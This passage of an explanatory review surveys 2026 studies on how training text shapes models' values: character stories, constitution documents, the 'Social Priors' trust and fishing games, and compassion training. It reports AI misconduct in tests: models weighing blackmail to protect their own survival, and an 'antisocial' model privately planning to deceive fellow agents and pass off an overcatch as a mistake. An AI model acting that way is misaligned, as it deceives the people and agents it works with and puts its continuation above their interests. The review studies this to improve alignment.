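The 12,000 stories described what the AI thought and felt as well as what it did. They were meant to show an AI in good mental health, which sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many were about ordinary exchanges with users. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of these features mattered. They believe portraying good mental health was important, but say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

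OpenAI's results also raise the possibility that some of the benefit came from reading about AI conduct of any kind. A comparison with 12,000 equally well-written stories about a callous AI would help settle this.

#### Do the reasons matter?

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that training examples work better when they include the reasons for good behavior. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that declines to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

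Training on conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice worked just as well, with far less text. This is surprising because the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma. In one printed example, the model trained this way considered blackmail and noted that the evidence could destroy the man's marriage. It rejected the idea mainly because blackmail would be manipulative, violate his privacy and put the model's survival above its integrity. This reasoning includes harm to the man, but is mostly about what kind of AI the model should be.

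The models' answers about themselves are further evidence of a learned character. After training on documents about the constitution, the models answered somewhat differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A model can therefore learn Claude's values well without fully treating them as its own.

#### Which characters does a model learn from?

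Tice and colleagues found that two kinds of fiction improved their models much less than the documents about specific high-stakes choices did. They rewrote more than 5,000 out-of-copyright stories to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. They also used nearly 29,000 new stories about an invented kind of virtuous being.

Novels contain a lot of scenery and plot, and the AI often wasn't the main character. Tice and colleagues also suspect that their models were too small to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about designing a successor. Their more successful documents closely resembled the test questions, an advantage that Anthropic's stories didn't have.

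Stories about humans can affect a model too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, some helpful and some dismissive. The assistant selectively took on the behaviour and preferences of the characters it resembled. In one experiment, the helpful characters liked to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows, so the researchers could tell whose preferences the assistant had picked up.

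The Italian children who heard passages from Harry Potter offer a loose parallel, since only those who most wanted to be like Harry seemed to become more tolerant. But this result also suggests a limit on what stories can do for models. If a model learns mostly from characters already like it, a kind character may have little influence on a callous model.

### Documents about people's motives

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what a model read about how people treat one another, which none of these other studies did. They used matched documents about people who use AI chatbots. For 1,625 realistic situations, they had an AI write four versions of each document, with the same task and setting but a different main motive. In one set, researchers ask for a literature review to share findings with the public, finish the review, advance their careers or mislead funders,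 depending on the version. The team then trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 documents each.

The copies adopted the view of people in the documents they read. The copy that read about exploitative users, which Kumar and colleagues call the antisocial model, also described the world in general as less good and less safe. It attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. When a user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate over a car repair, the original model described someone who felt unappreciated, while the antisocial model described someone using the task as emotional leverage.

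These effects appeared even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training text and web text made up the rest. The model then endorsed the documents' view of users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone.

#### What the money games measure

Kumar and colleagues used a trust game to see whether these beliefs affected behaviour. The model starts with an imaginary $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return.

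Sending money can express either trust or generosity. Let r be the share of the tripled money that the sender expects back, and let w be how much the sender values a dollar for the other player compared with a dollar for itself. The value of sending one dollar is then:

3r - 1 + 3w(1 - r)

A sender with w = 0.2 gains 0.80 by this measure if it expects half of the money back, but loses 0.16 if it expects a tenth. So it will send money in the first case and keep it in the second, although it cares equally about the other player in both. A difference in how much senders send is evidence that they differ in concern only if they expect the same return.

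The model that read about helpful users, the prosocial one, did expect more back from strangers than the antisocial model, and it sent more. Much of the difference could therefore be a matter of belief. After seeing that a person had exploited others in ten past exchanges, the antisocial model sent that person $0.08 on average. But it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The other player kept whatever the device didn't send back, so the model seems to have been unwilling to rely on a person, not to enrich one. (A player who wanted to keep its money would have sent little in either case, so it's also possible that the model didn't fully grasp the game.)

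Some results suggest that the models differ in more than their beliefs. After ten generous exchanges by another AI user, both models predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent $10, but the prosocial model sent about $8.60 and the antisocial model only $3.70. By the formula, unequal transfers despite equal predictions would point to unequal concern. However, the researchers asked for the predictions separately, and the models may not have used them when deciding how much to send.

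The dictator game is a cleaner test because the other player can't return anything. With r at zero, sending money makes sense only if w is above a third. The prosocial model gave more to AI users on average, but the antisocial model's results varied considerably across three training runs.

Another test of concern would be whether prosocial training makes a model kind even to people it has reason to distrust. The trust game came close to testing this, but the results were inconsistent. The prosocial model sent nothing when the record showed three exploitative exchanges, but about $4.30 when it showed ten. Concern is an unlikely explanation, because someone who forgave a cheat out of concern probably wouldn't need to see more cheating first.

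#### One bad fisherman

In another simulation, five AI agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches in private and then talked. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If every agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake refills.

Five copies of the original model kept this going for all 12 months. When an antisocial model replaced one of them, the lake failed in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial model caught 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. In one run, it planned to exceed an agreed limit by an amount it could pass off as a mistake, and then apologised.

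The failed lakes exaggerate the difference between the models. If one fisher first catches 23.3 tons and the other four catch 10 each, 36.7 tons remain, which double to 73.4. Even if all five then took only 10 tons each, the lake would run out in the third month. One greedy catch can therefore ruin the group unless the others cut back. The planned deception is better evidence that the model had become willing to treat others badly.

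The antisocial model's behavior might still follow from a belief about others, since an agent that expects everyone to grab what they can has a reason to grab first. But suspicion alone should have made the model more careful, and it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did (0.27 compared with 0.03, where 1 is full help). Perhaps it had learned that exploitation is normal and that assistants go along with it, much as listeners to *New Dawn* in Rwanda changed their view of what others accept.

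The evidence that reading about kind people made the model kinder is weaker. Groups of five prosocial models lasted the full 12 months in only 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so every time. The prosocial model might have been more generous than the antisocial one but no better than the original, which read neither set.

#### Was it only the tone?

Documents about exploitation are unpleasant to read, so Kumar and colleagues tested whether tone explained the change by also training models on accounts of good or bad luck that nobody caused. When these models described a user, they mentioned manipulation or something similar about 4 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the antisocial model, so a gloomy tone doesn't explain the change in beliefs about people. The researchers couldn't get meaningful results from these models in the fishing simulation, so tone might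 still have contributed to the behaviour there.

They also trained a model on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AIs, and it endorsed the cynical claims about users only 7.8 percent of the time. When it replaced one agent at the lake, 5 of 15 groups survived, and it hardly ever planned to deceive the other agents. So text can change a model's beliefs about people separately from its beliefs about AIs, and the two changes lead to different behaviour.

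The documents about exploitative users also described assistants behaving badly, which might explain the results. But when the team trained a model on new documents that left out how assistants behave, it was still distrustful and still ruined the lake. Many of the results also appeared in OLMo, but some didn't. For example, the antisocial version of OLMo sent strangers less than the prosocial version but expected slightly more back.

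*Social Priors* provides strong evidence that reading about people changes what a model believes about them, and fairly strong evidence that it changes how the model treats others in simulations. No real person lost anything in those simulations, so the study can't show how these models would treat someone who could be hurt.

### Documents about compassion

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach compassion itself. They chose compassion for animals partly because ordinary training does little to target it, which makes any change easier to trace. They trained some copies of a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents and others on a similar number of example conversations. The documents looked like institutional reports and policy papers that treat welfare as a normal part of good decisions. In the conversations, an assistant gave compassionate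 answers to questions about animals.

The researchers tested the models with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and unfamiliar creatures that might be able to suffer. Another AI scored the answers, and a model couldn't do well just by refusing to discuss the subject.

| Unrelated training afterwards | Score after compassion documents | Score after example conversations |
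|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 examples | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 examples | 52% | 52% |

The model trained on documents had a large advantage over the one trained on conversations at first, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary assistant training. The document model also learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the conversation model, so we can't tell whether documents teach compassion better or whether that model simply had more to learn from.

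The conversation model's scores are also odd. They rose from 40 to 52 percent during training that had nothing to do with animals, so the test must be partly measuring something else, such as how fully a model answers questions.

Another weakness in the scoring is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, both wrote the main training documents and judged the answers. When the researchers compared documents written by different models, Gemini's led to a score of about 47 percent, while those by models from xAI and Anthropic led to 37 and 38 percent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may write better training text, but it could also have given higher scores to answers that sounded like its own.

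Models that read the animal documents scored higher on compassion for humans than models that read about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained after further training. This result suggests that the models learned something more general than a rule about animals. However, the test of human compassion had only 15 questions, and some of those covered other subjects.

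A general expectation about AIs could also explain this. The main documents were meant to link compassion to the model's identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and some stated that AIs trained to have these qualities naturally develop empathy. A model that learns to expect such assistants to care about animals is unlikely to predict that they are indifferent to people. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI worked better than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from what the model learned about assistants.

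The documents also consistently linked compassion to efficiency, innovation and other good results. They may have taught the model to recommend kindness for its benefits, much as the grandfather in Aydin and colleagues' proposed training text promises that others will return kindness. To distinguish this motive from concern, researchers could test whether the model still protects an animal or a person when doing so makes a project slower and more expensive.

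Training for compassion could also have unwanted effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. A model trained to be warm may learn to agree with people even when disagreeing would help them more. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how other values changed. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted how training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of .05), while comparisons of the model's internal activity predicted this much better (.45). Developers who want to teach compassion therefore can't rely on the meaning of the word to predict what else will change.

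### How much survives later training?

An effect that disappears in post-training won't matter much to users. The advantage from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's compassion documents soon faded, while the benefit from Tice and colleagues' good examples lasted. The first study used about 5 million tokens of text and the second about 5.5 billion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also point out that they added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models.

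Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training a model on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good answers, and that the two kinds of training worked well together. However, they chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour. They don't claim that the documents would protect a model whose rewards encourage cheating, which is Byrnes's worry.

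Earlier reading can also change what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then on identical example conversations. The models could learn different values depending on which documents they had read. An example of a patient reply might teach one model to put the customer first and another to protect the company's reputation.

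Pretraining may even influence the scores used in post-training. Developers often train a reward model to score an assistant's answers as people would. They usually start with an existing language model and train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each one to score every possible reply to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. One built from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built from Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

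Across 54 versions of such questions, reward models built from Gemma tended to score words about relationships higher, and those built from Llama tended to score words about individual achievement higher. The base models showed the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed as they added more human preferences, and it had mostly closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between reward models built from Qwen and the others. The gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

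Training text could therefore affect an assistant in two ways, through its own base model and through the reward model that grades it. But Christian and colleagues didn't control what Llama and Gemma were trained on, and the two differ in many other ways, so we can't trace the difference to particular texts. Preferring the word "love" is also very weak evidence of concern. A reward model that gives the word top marks might score a reply to the widow highly for sounding affectionate, even if the reply never tells her that she has bought the wrong thing.
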